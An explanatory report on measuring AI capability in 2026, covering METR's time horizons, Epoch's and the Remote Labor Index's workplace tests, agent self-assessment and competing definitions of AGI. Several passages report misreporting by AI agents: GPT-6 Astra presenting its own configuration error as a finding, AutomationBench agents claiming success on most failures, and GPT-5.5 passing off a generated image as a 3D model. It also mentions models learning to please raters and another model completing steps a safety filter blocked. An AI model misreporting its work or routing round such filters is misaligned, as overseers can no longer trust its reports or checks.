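Many tasks have no quick check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction. The choice may take years to produce results, and even then it can be hard to tell whether the idea was good or the researcher was lucky. A model cannot make 10,000 such choices and learn from the outcomes. Developers can ask people to rate its proposals instead, but that is slow, and the model may learn to please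 the raters rather than to choose well.

### METR's time horizon

If checkers matter this much, models should be further ahead on tasks that have them. METR's work is the best evidence on this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and the model usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

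METR first pays professionals, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, to do the tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵏ)

where t is the human time for a task, P(t) is the model's chance of success, H is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals H, the fraction t/H is 1 and the chance is one half.

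Requiring more reliable success shortens the horizon a great deal. When OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's figures for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. An 80% success rate requires (t/H)ᵏ to equal 1/4, so with t at 25 minutes and H at 137, k is about 0.81. On the same curve, GPT-5 would have a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and 90% reliability would limit a user to tasks of about nine minutes.

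Results also vary widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying helps with only some of these tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

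METR needed the harder tasks because the old ones were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). The January revision had more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, but only to 31. That month Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she already thought that guess was much too low. The figure of 27 hours is close to her guess, though METR measured it on different tasks.

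### How far to trust the human times

The main weakness of the time horizon is that nobody knows exactly how long the tasks take people. METR averages the times of those who succeeded, but some tasks have only a few successful attempts, and for others METR relies on an expert's guess. Leaving out people who failed makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. But the people METR hires are new to each project, which often makes tasks look longer than they would be for someone who already knew the code.

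In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A constant error shifts every model's horizon by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the growth rate. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, because the long tasks would then look too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

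The same proportional increase in human time may also not represent the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as human time increases. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons exaggerates how much models improved, but the recent growth does not, because it is all above 30 minutes.

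The rapid growth on METR's tasks still holds in both reanalyses, but neither can show that it extends to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam derived the projections from models' scores on a broader index of AI tests, which may account for part of the gap. The rest is probably because real work is messier than the tasks METR chooses, which need little background and have a clear measure of success.

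### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November report also included tasks without an automatic check. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. If checkable rewards had driven much of the progress, one would expect this contrast with the coding results.

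The evaluation result is hard to interpret without knowing how many designs by outside human experts would have satisfied the same judges. But METR saw a similar weakness in June, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. The model was given 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed (METR, 2026). On a more open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most.

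Models can do worse than people on such tasks and still be improving quickly. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks too. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that checkability is a matter of degree and that models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. One of Todd's examples is LMCA, a collection of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety from the nonprofit Redwood Research. Experts and models both score each argument, and models are judged by how closely their scores match the experts'. Models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend continues, they will match the experts in the first half of 2028.

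LMCA also shows how developers can make a vague task partly checkable, by collecting expert judgments and rewarding agreement with them. This works less well for original ideas, because the experts may not recognise them. It is also expensive, though a company that spends billions on training can afford many experts. Models do lag on judgment tasks, but nothing in METR's results suggests that the lag is permanent.

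### From proving theorems to improving AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, drew a much more alarming conclusion from the proof than Marcus did. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that the methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including "make AI better at making AI". He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that could produce weapons-grade uranium.

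Yudkowsky also points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign before AI solved it, so it wasn't singled out afterwards because of AI's success. AI's earlier successes in mathematics are open to that doubt, because some famous problems may have been easier for AI than for people, and the public heard about the ones it solved. Shortly before the announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus still projected a solution around 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters there rarely update their numbers, but even an up-to-date forecast would have been years off.

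This is good evidence that AI's ability in mathematics extends to problems that nobody selected for it, but weaker evidence about other fields. METR's results support Yudkowsky's claim for programming, where models have also improved dramatically with the help of automatic checks. But "anything you can definitely test" is too broad, because the test also has to be quick and cheap. A clinical trial can definitely test a drug, but it may take years and put patients at risk, so a model cannot run thousands of trials to learn from its mistakes.

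Only part of AI research has checkable answers. A computer can measure how fast a small model trains, for example. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, relying mainly on a task of this kind and on information from Anthropic. Deciding which experiments to run, or which measure of success to trust, requires a kind of judgment that METR still finds weak in AI models. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research.

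Partial automation may be enough to speed up AI research considerably. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. METR published the assessment two weeks before the Riemann proof, so the proof's methods cannot explain the speed-up. But the speed-up shows that AI can accelerate AI research while people still make many of the decisions that no computer can check.

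## Can current models do the work of a research institute's staff?

Most office work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks a proof. A manager judges a report or a chart by whether it is good enough to use, and in 2026 two projects measured AI by roughly that standard. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gave leading models its own employees' tasks. The Remote Labor Index tested AI on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The best models still fell short on most of this work, though they are improving quickly.

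### Epoch's eleven tasks

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried to hand his own tasks to AI. It failed all of them, and he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a larger attempt in October, in which six models each tried 11 tasks in five areas. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists these areas as graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

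Epoch graded the results against rubrics, lists of requirements that it would also apply to an employee's work. A model's score is the share of requirements it met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if a person had submitted it.

The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, struggled even with well-defined work.

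A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested those two newer models and four others. None met Epoch's standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The new models may still have improved a good deal, since this result alone doesn't show how much closer they came to the standard.

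### A chart that passed and an experiment that failed

Making a basic chart was the clearest success. It is the only task where Fable 5.1's first attempt is usually good enough for Epoch to use without correction, so Epoch took it out of the evaluation and now partly automates that step in its daily work.

Fable 5.1 did much worse at making a graphic in Epoch's house style. It had plenty of examples to learn from, but it crammed in so much information that readers would have struggled to find the point. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Fable could evidently draw a chart, but it failed to work out what to leave out, which the examples showed and no instruction spelled out.

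GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment that tested other AI models. It had to limit how much text each model could produce, and it set the limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would have looked into why so many answers were missing, raised the limit and run the experiment again.

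The low limit was an ordinary mistake, but the interpretation was more harmful because it would have misled readers of Astra's report about the models. Hong and colleagues note a related weakness in planning, where models can suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn them into feasible experiments.

### What a 65% average means

A score of 65% may come from meeting the easy requirements, and a piece of work usually has to meet all its requirements before anyone can use it. The score therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of Epoch's work, or that it is 65% of the way to doing all of it.

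Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the rest. It then has about a 1.3% chance of meeting all ten. At 90% per requirement, the chance is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Real requirements are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show how the average share of requirements a model meets can rise for years while it completes hardly any tasks, and how the number of completed tasks can then rise quickly. Hong and colleagues expect something like this, with people handing tasks to AI one after another as it reaches the standard for each.

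The average would also have been about 68% instead of 65% if the chart task had stayed in as a twelfth task with full marks. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once models can do them, the average could stay well below 100% even as AI takes over more of the institute's work.

Eleven tasks from one employer are also a small sample, and with only one attempt at each, chance could have a large effect on the results. Epoch's work is mostly research, writing and programming on a computer, which should suit language models better than most jobs do. But Epoch publishes its work under its own name and may judge it more strictly than many employers would.

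### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index has a much larger sample, with 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, product design, video animation, music and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI. A few long projects raise the averages to 29 hours and about $600.

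All the projects are real jobs that freelancers completed on the website Upwork. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version of the work. Human evaluators then compare it with the freelancer's, judging as a reasonable client would. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they consider the AI's work at least as good.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, with 0.8%. According to figures in a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, 35.7% of the failures involved incomplete or malformed files, and 45.6% involved work below a professional standard.

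By July 2026 the best rate had risen about sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for its Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These appear to be the latest scores, so the index does not yet cover GPT-6 Astra or the other models released that autumn, which would probably do better.

Some accounts put Fable 5's success rate at 16.1% rather than 15.8%, including Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, which covered the results in early July. The difference most likely comes from the number of projects counted, since 38 successes are 16.1% of 236 projects and 15.8% of 240. The earlier figure may have left out four projects that had no finished result and were later counted as failures. Fable 5 failed about five in six projects by either count.

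In one of those failures, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its rectangular stone replaced by a pointed oval one, plus realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier models' attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded, and a client would not have accepted the design.

### How much of the rise came from better tools

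The agents of July 2026 also had much more time and better tools. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. The July agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when a task needed it, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. The Center for AI Safety ran the models in the coding tools their makers sell, Claude Code and Codex, and added a tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing.

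The Center also added a second agent as a critic. The critic opened the worker's files, compared them with the brief and sent back a list of problems, and the worker revised until the critic approved the work or the money ran out. The limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The Center chose these limits so that most projects could finish, but some may still have run out of money.

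Better conditions probably explain only part of the rise. Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first agents, but it scored only about 4%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 ran under the same new conditions as Fable 5, apart from the budget, and scored about half as much or less, so most of Fable 5's lead seems to come from the model. But its $150 spending limit was close to the $200 that a client paid for the median project, so replacing a freelancer might save only a modest amount.

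Unlike on METR's mostly software tasks, models do no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that take people longer, so a time horizon can't summarise their ability on these projects. Models failed to transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

### Learning from experience

An employee can usually avoid repeating a mistake, but a language model can generally carry a lesson forward only as text, such as notes or a summary of earlier work. To test how well this works, Epoch uses Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game that models are unlikely to have memorised.

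Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the set-up. A model plays the opening part of the game ten times, and a game takes an experienced person two to four hours. The first eight games are for practice. The better of the last two counts as the score, out of 21 possible objectives that the model has to discover for itself. To separate learning from initial skill, Epoch also gives the model only two games and tells it to score as highly as it can straight away:

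learning score = best of two games after practice − best of two games without practice

At the time of an outside audit by Generality Labs in July 2026, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. The audit found that the models' notes contradicted themselves and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. By October, practice helped Claude Opus 5.5 achieve five more objectives in one version of the test, and helped other leading models achieve two or three more. Since Astra's release, leading models have scored above the median human player on average and have occasionally matched the best.

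This gap is closing quickly, at least for lessons that fit in notes. The comparison with humans is less reliable because only 13 people completed the experiment, and some already knew the game. Epoch also found that extending a run from 10 games to 18 made little difference, so models may learn the main lessons early and then stop improving. Someone who has worked at an institute for five years knows a lot that nobody wrote down, and eight practice games are too few to show whether an AI system could build up comparable knowledge.

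### Visual and spatial work

Many Remote Labor Index projects require an agent to operate a design program by looking at the screen. Floor plans became more accurate and animations smoother with each newer model, but Fable 5's sample floor plan, animation and ring still fell short of what a client would accept.

More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, and took about 40 minutes per task. It reported 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, its model from July.

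Models have improved even more at Slay the Spire, a card strategy game that they play by clicking on the screen. According to Mantell and Stewart, in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% and Astra 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Models may know the game from their training data, since it is almost ten years old, but Astra also won 35% of games at the hardest level of this year's sequel, where top players win about 95%.

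Navigating a screen is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, but design also takes taste and spatial precision, so a model that can find every button in a 3D program may still shape the prongs of a ring badly.

### Checking work and telling the truth about it

Astra's pilot experiment was an example of a wider problem with agents' reports on their own work. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* tests agents on office routines that involve several apps, such as updating a customer's record and notifying the sales team. In one analysis of models from spring 2026, Opus reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%, so a manager who relied on these reports would have missed most of the mistakes.

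Overall success on this test is still low, because an agent fails if it gets any part of the routine wrong. Zapier later published a result in which Fable 5.1 completed 31.4% of the tasks. Opus 5 helped on about 40% of them because Fable's safety filter blocked certain steps.

The Center for AI Safety found that its agents also overrated their own work, so it added the critic. The critic improved results, so an AI system could catch some of the errors when it checked for them. But a critic built from the same kind of model can miss the same errors.

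The Center tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it tuned on older models until the judge's overall pass rate matched theirs. The judge was far too generous to newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing models but not for deciding whether a client should pay for a project.

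GPT-5.5's bathroom design shows how such a judge can go wrong. The client asked for realistic pictures of the redesigned room. GPT-5.5 supplied a convincing one, but it made this with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, and judges built from current models often can't do that reliably.

Plain factual errors seem to be a smaller problem than they were. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about using AI, tried Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges that its remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which are false statements that a model makes up. This is one experienced user's impression, and confirming it would require a count of errors.

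Models' false reports about their own work may be harder to eliminate. In October Epoch AI published an article on whether AI could automate AI research, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The article and Astra's mistaken finding the same month suggest that the problem Zapier measured in spring persisted into autumn, though it may have become less common.

### Physical work

None of these tests covers physical work. The Remote Labor Index includes only work that freelancers can deliver online. OpenAI's GDPval draws its tasks from 44 occupations, but only ones that people do largely on a computer. Agents' Last Exam is limited to "non-physical industries". Mollick also leaves physical work out of his definition of AGI.

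These tests therefore don't measure how well AI can fit a pipe or lift a patient, or whether it is getting better at such tasks. Even a perfect score on all of them would not show that AI can do physical work. Drawing an accurate floor plan takes spatial skill, but a robot in the same room also has to grip objects it has never touched and recover when they slip. Claims that AI can do "most jobs" are often based on computer work alone, which leaves out nurses, cooks, builders and a large part of everyone else's working day.

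### Do such tests understate the models?

A low score can reflect poor tools as well as a weak model. MBABench 2.0 gives AI agents 101 financial modelling tasks in spreadsheets, and on Snorkel AI's leaderboard Astra passes 15.8% of them in Codex but 7.9% in ChatGPT. Agents may also lack professional software. Brand and Burnham point out that the Remote Labor Index's desktop runs Linux, which Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't support. Agents there have to use free alternatives, such as GIMP and FreeCAD, that many professionals would avoid.

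Settings that are fair to every model can also be hard to find. In Epoch's board game, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the software summarised older text early, while Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Epoch now has the software summarise later for the Fable models than for the others. Epoch also agrees with the auditors that the test probably understates how much models could learn.

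The objection was strong against the first Remote Labor Index results, which had a one-hour limit. It is much weaker against the July results, when agents had a full day, dozens of programs and a critic. It also doesn't explain what happened at Epoch. Astra couldn't ask a colleague about the pilot experiment, as a new employee could have, but it shouldn't have needed one to suspect that a blank answer might mean a technical fault.

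### Or do they overstate them?

Brand and Burnham raise the opposite concern. In the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, the agent gets everything it needs at the start and then works alone. Real clients change their minds, leave things out and expect questions, and an office worker has to know which company policies apply and which files are out of date. An agent could complete every project in the index and still not be able to do the freelancer's job, which includes finding out what the client wants.

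Scores on public test questions may also overstate what the models can do, because developers can train on those questions or similar ones. Mercor, a company that makes evaluations and training data for AI developers, has extended GDPval with new tasks. Claude Opus 5 scores 85.6% on the original public tasks and 62.9% on the extended version, while Fable 5 scores 78.6% and 65.3%. The new tasks may be harder, but that alone would not easily explain why Fable 5 went from seven points behind Opus 5 to slightly ahead.

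The standard for success also matters. Researchers at MIT estimated that AI's success rate on text tasks was rising by up to 11 percentage points a year and that most models would manage 80% to 95% of such tasks by 2029. But as Fortune (2026) reported, they counted work as successful if it was "minimally sufficient". Epoch expects more than that from its staff, so the same piece of writing could meet the MIT standard and fail Epoch's.

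An overall score also depends on which fields the testers include. GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers fields where its designers think the best AI will be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and biology. It deliberately omits government and real estate. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. The overall ranking would mislead an employer who needs a programmer.

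Both objections can be right, because they concern different questions. Better tools would probably let current models complete more of the 240 freelance projects, and more realistic tasks would probably show that the models are further from doing whole jobs than they appear. Epoch's test partly avoids the second problem because its models had to gather context and use several tools, so it is the better guide to whether models can replace staff.

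Even models that scored perfectly only on self-contained tasks would change how people work. Brand and Burnham expect professionals to spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do with coding agents. The time saved depends on how long the checking takes. If a report takes ten hours to write and an AI draft takes three hours to check and correct, the draft saves seven hours. But it may save no time if the reviewer has to rerun the experiment to find out whether the draft's main result is real.

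## Was GPT-6 Astra artificial general intelligence?

In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia, referring to GPT-6 Astra, both said that AGI had arrived, or probably had. Astra was one of the models whose work fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its own staff. It meets the loosest definitions of AGI, but so did the chatbots of 2023. For the stricter definitions, the public evidence either counts against Astra or is missing.

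### What Brockman, Huang and OpenAI said

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. At a press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He expected people to eventually date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added that "it might be about this model". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

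Brockman had also discussed AGI before the launch, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026). AGI Society quotes him as saying in that interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But 卜淑情 (2026), who covered the interview for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, reports that he also said, less definitely, that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. His claim was therefore more about the period than about Astra.

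Jensen Huang was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and congratulating OpenAI. *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026) reproduces the post, which also advertises the roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips that trained Astra and the 400,000 "coming online next". Eleven days earlier, Huang had told investors that AI had already achieved AGI "for many tasks", an odd qualification for general intelligence, and that such milestones were "kind of senseless".

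Huang had already declared in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang defined AGI then as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but did not mention this definition in September. The technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build such a company, but that this remains hypothetical until somebody sees one.

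OpenAI as a company was more careful. Its launch post calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and uses "AGI" only in the names of ARC Prize's tests. Franzen (2026) writes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, but this attribution seems to rest on Brockman's briefing. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman did not say yes. He replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

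### What the word once did in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

The trigger Brockman mentioned had been worth a great deal of money. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights to use only the technology OpenAI developed before reaching AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened, so the company could, at least on paper, deny its largest investor the rights to any later technology by declaring that it had reached AGI.

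In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had later agreed to define AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's early investors. That made a dispute easier to settle, but profit is a strange measure of intelligence. It also depends on running costs and competition, so a brilliant system could fail the test and a mediocre one could pass.

A new agreement in October 2025 took the decision away from the board. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. But if the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models for outside developers.

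In April 2026 the companies removed the trigger. OpenAI now pays Microsoft its share until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of how far the technology advances. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI launched Astra on Amazon's cloud as well as Microsoft's.

Brockman's remark therefore had no effect on the contract. This removes one reason to suspect it, since OpenAI could not escape its payments by claiming AGI. But the only formal check on such a claim was also gone. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft would have had billions of dollars at stake in disputing a formal declaration, and experts would have had to examine Astra. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that a company loses nothing by using it as one.

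### Definitions based on work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" but sets no test for it. A fair test would compare Astra with workers across the economy, and nobody has done that.

The closest available evidence suggests that Astra does not qualify. Epoch tested Astra on eleven tasks and found none of its work good enough to accept from an employee. In OpenAI's launch figures, Astra completes 41.4% of the office routines in AutomationBench. That is more than double the 18.1% completed by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's July model, but a clerk who failed well over half of such routines would not keep the job. Astra also scores 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks and 50.0% on its internal design tasks. None of these scores comes with a human score for comparison, so they are stronger evidence that Astra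 is unreliable than that people do better.

The charter doesn't exclude physical work either. If value is measured by wages and computer jobs accounted for 40% of all wages, a system that beat everyone at those jobs would still not outperform people at "most" economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to defining AGI by economic value. She told Information Age that this value depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If wages are the measure, a change in nurses' pay could change whether the same system counts as AGI. Johnson also said the definition neglects care and ethical judgement.

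METR uses a clearer but harder definition. An AGI must automate most non-physical work, do it as well as an expert would, and manage complex projects that take months. This leaves out physical work but demands expert quality. Time horizons give a rough idea of the distance. The best public models of November 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months by METR's estimate. A project of three working months takes about 500 hours. If the trend continued, models would reach that length in

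3.6 × log₂(500 / 27) ≈ 15 months

That would be early 2028. Even then the models would fail half the time, and METR measured the 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, which much office work lacks. Astra was not AGI by METR's definition, and this is probably the safest of the verdicts here.

Others look for AGI in its effects on the economy. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has suggested 10% annual growth as the mark of true AGI. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that if investors expected such growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, so 10% growth would mean real rates near 10%. Real rates in September were far below that.

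This is evidence about what investors expect, and they may be wrong. A system could also have the ability long before companies reorganise around it. In his own experiment, Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Because this was a different model, the experiment doesn't show what Astra would have done.

### Google DeepMind's levels

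The 2023 DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI* does not treat AGI as a single threshold. For general systems it has five ranks, all limited to non-physical tasks:

| Rank | Standard |
|---|---|
| Emerging AGI | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent AGI | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert AGI | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso AGI | At least as good as the top 1% |
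| Superhuman AGI | Better than everyone |

A system has to meet the standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, and may far exceed it on some. The paper describes "Competent AGI" as the closest match to what people had usually meant by AGI.

Astra is at least Emerging AGI, a rank ChatGPT already held in 2023. It is far above the median professional in mathematics and programming, but "most cognitive tasks" also includes editing, teaching, negotiating and running a meeting. The paper doesn't specify which tasks to test, so people could agree on every published score and still disagree about whether Astra is Emerging or Competent.

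In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more detailed framework to reduce this ambiguity. An AI-written summary on the news digest Endigest lists ten abilities, such as attention, memory and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks for each ability to an AI system and a representative sample of people, then see where the system falls in the human range. This would specify whom the system is being compared with, which most definitions leave open. But Google announced the framework together with a contest to build the tests, so they were not yet ready to be used on Astra when the framework was published.

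### Ten abilities and two ways to average them

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and many co-authors, including Gary Marcus, went further by proposing a numerical AGI score. It defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The score covers ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which the paper describes as the basis of almost all major individual intelligence tests since about 2000. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total, and 100% would be AGI.

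These are the paper's scores for two older models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40% | 40% |
| Vision | 0% | 40% |
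| Hearing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Average** | **27%** | **57%** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%. Both figures are plain averages, so full marks in mathematics can offset a complete inability to store new memories. A score above 50% therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI.

Fares Fourati objected to this in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). Fourati uses the generalised mean, which has an adjustable exponent p:

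M(p) = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten scores. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which is 57% for GPT-5. The lower p is, the more low scores reduce the result. At p = ½, the formula averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result, which gives 49%. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, so its geometric mean is zero.

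Fourati averages the results for every exponent p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 about 24%. The exact figure depends slightly on how one handles the zero score, because the formula is undefined there for negative exponents. GPT-5 can therefore be 57%, 24% or 0% of the way to AGI on the same scores, depending on the averaging method.

The two rules can also give very different measures of progress. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0% to 40%, its ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 56%.

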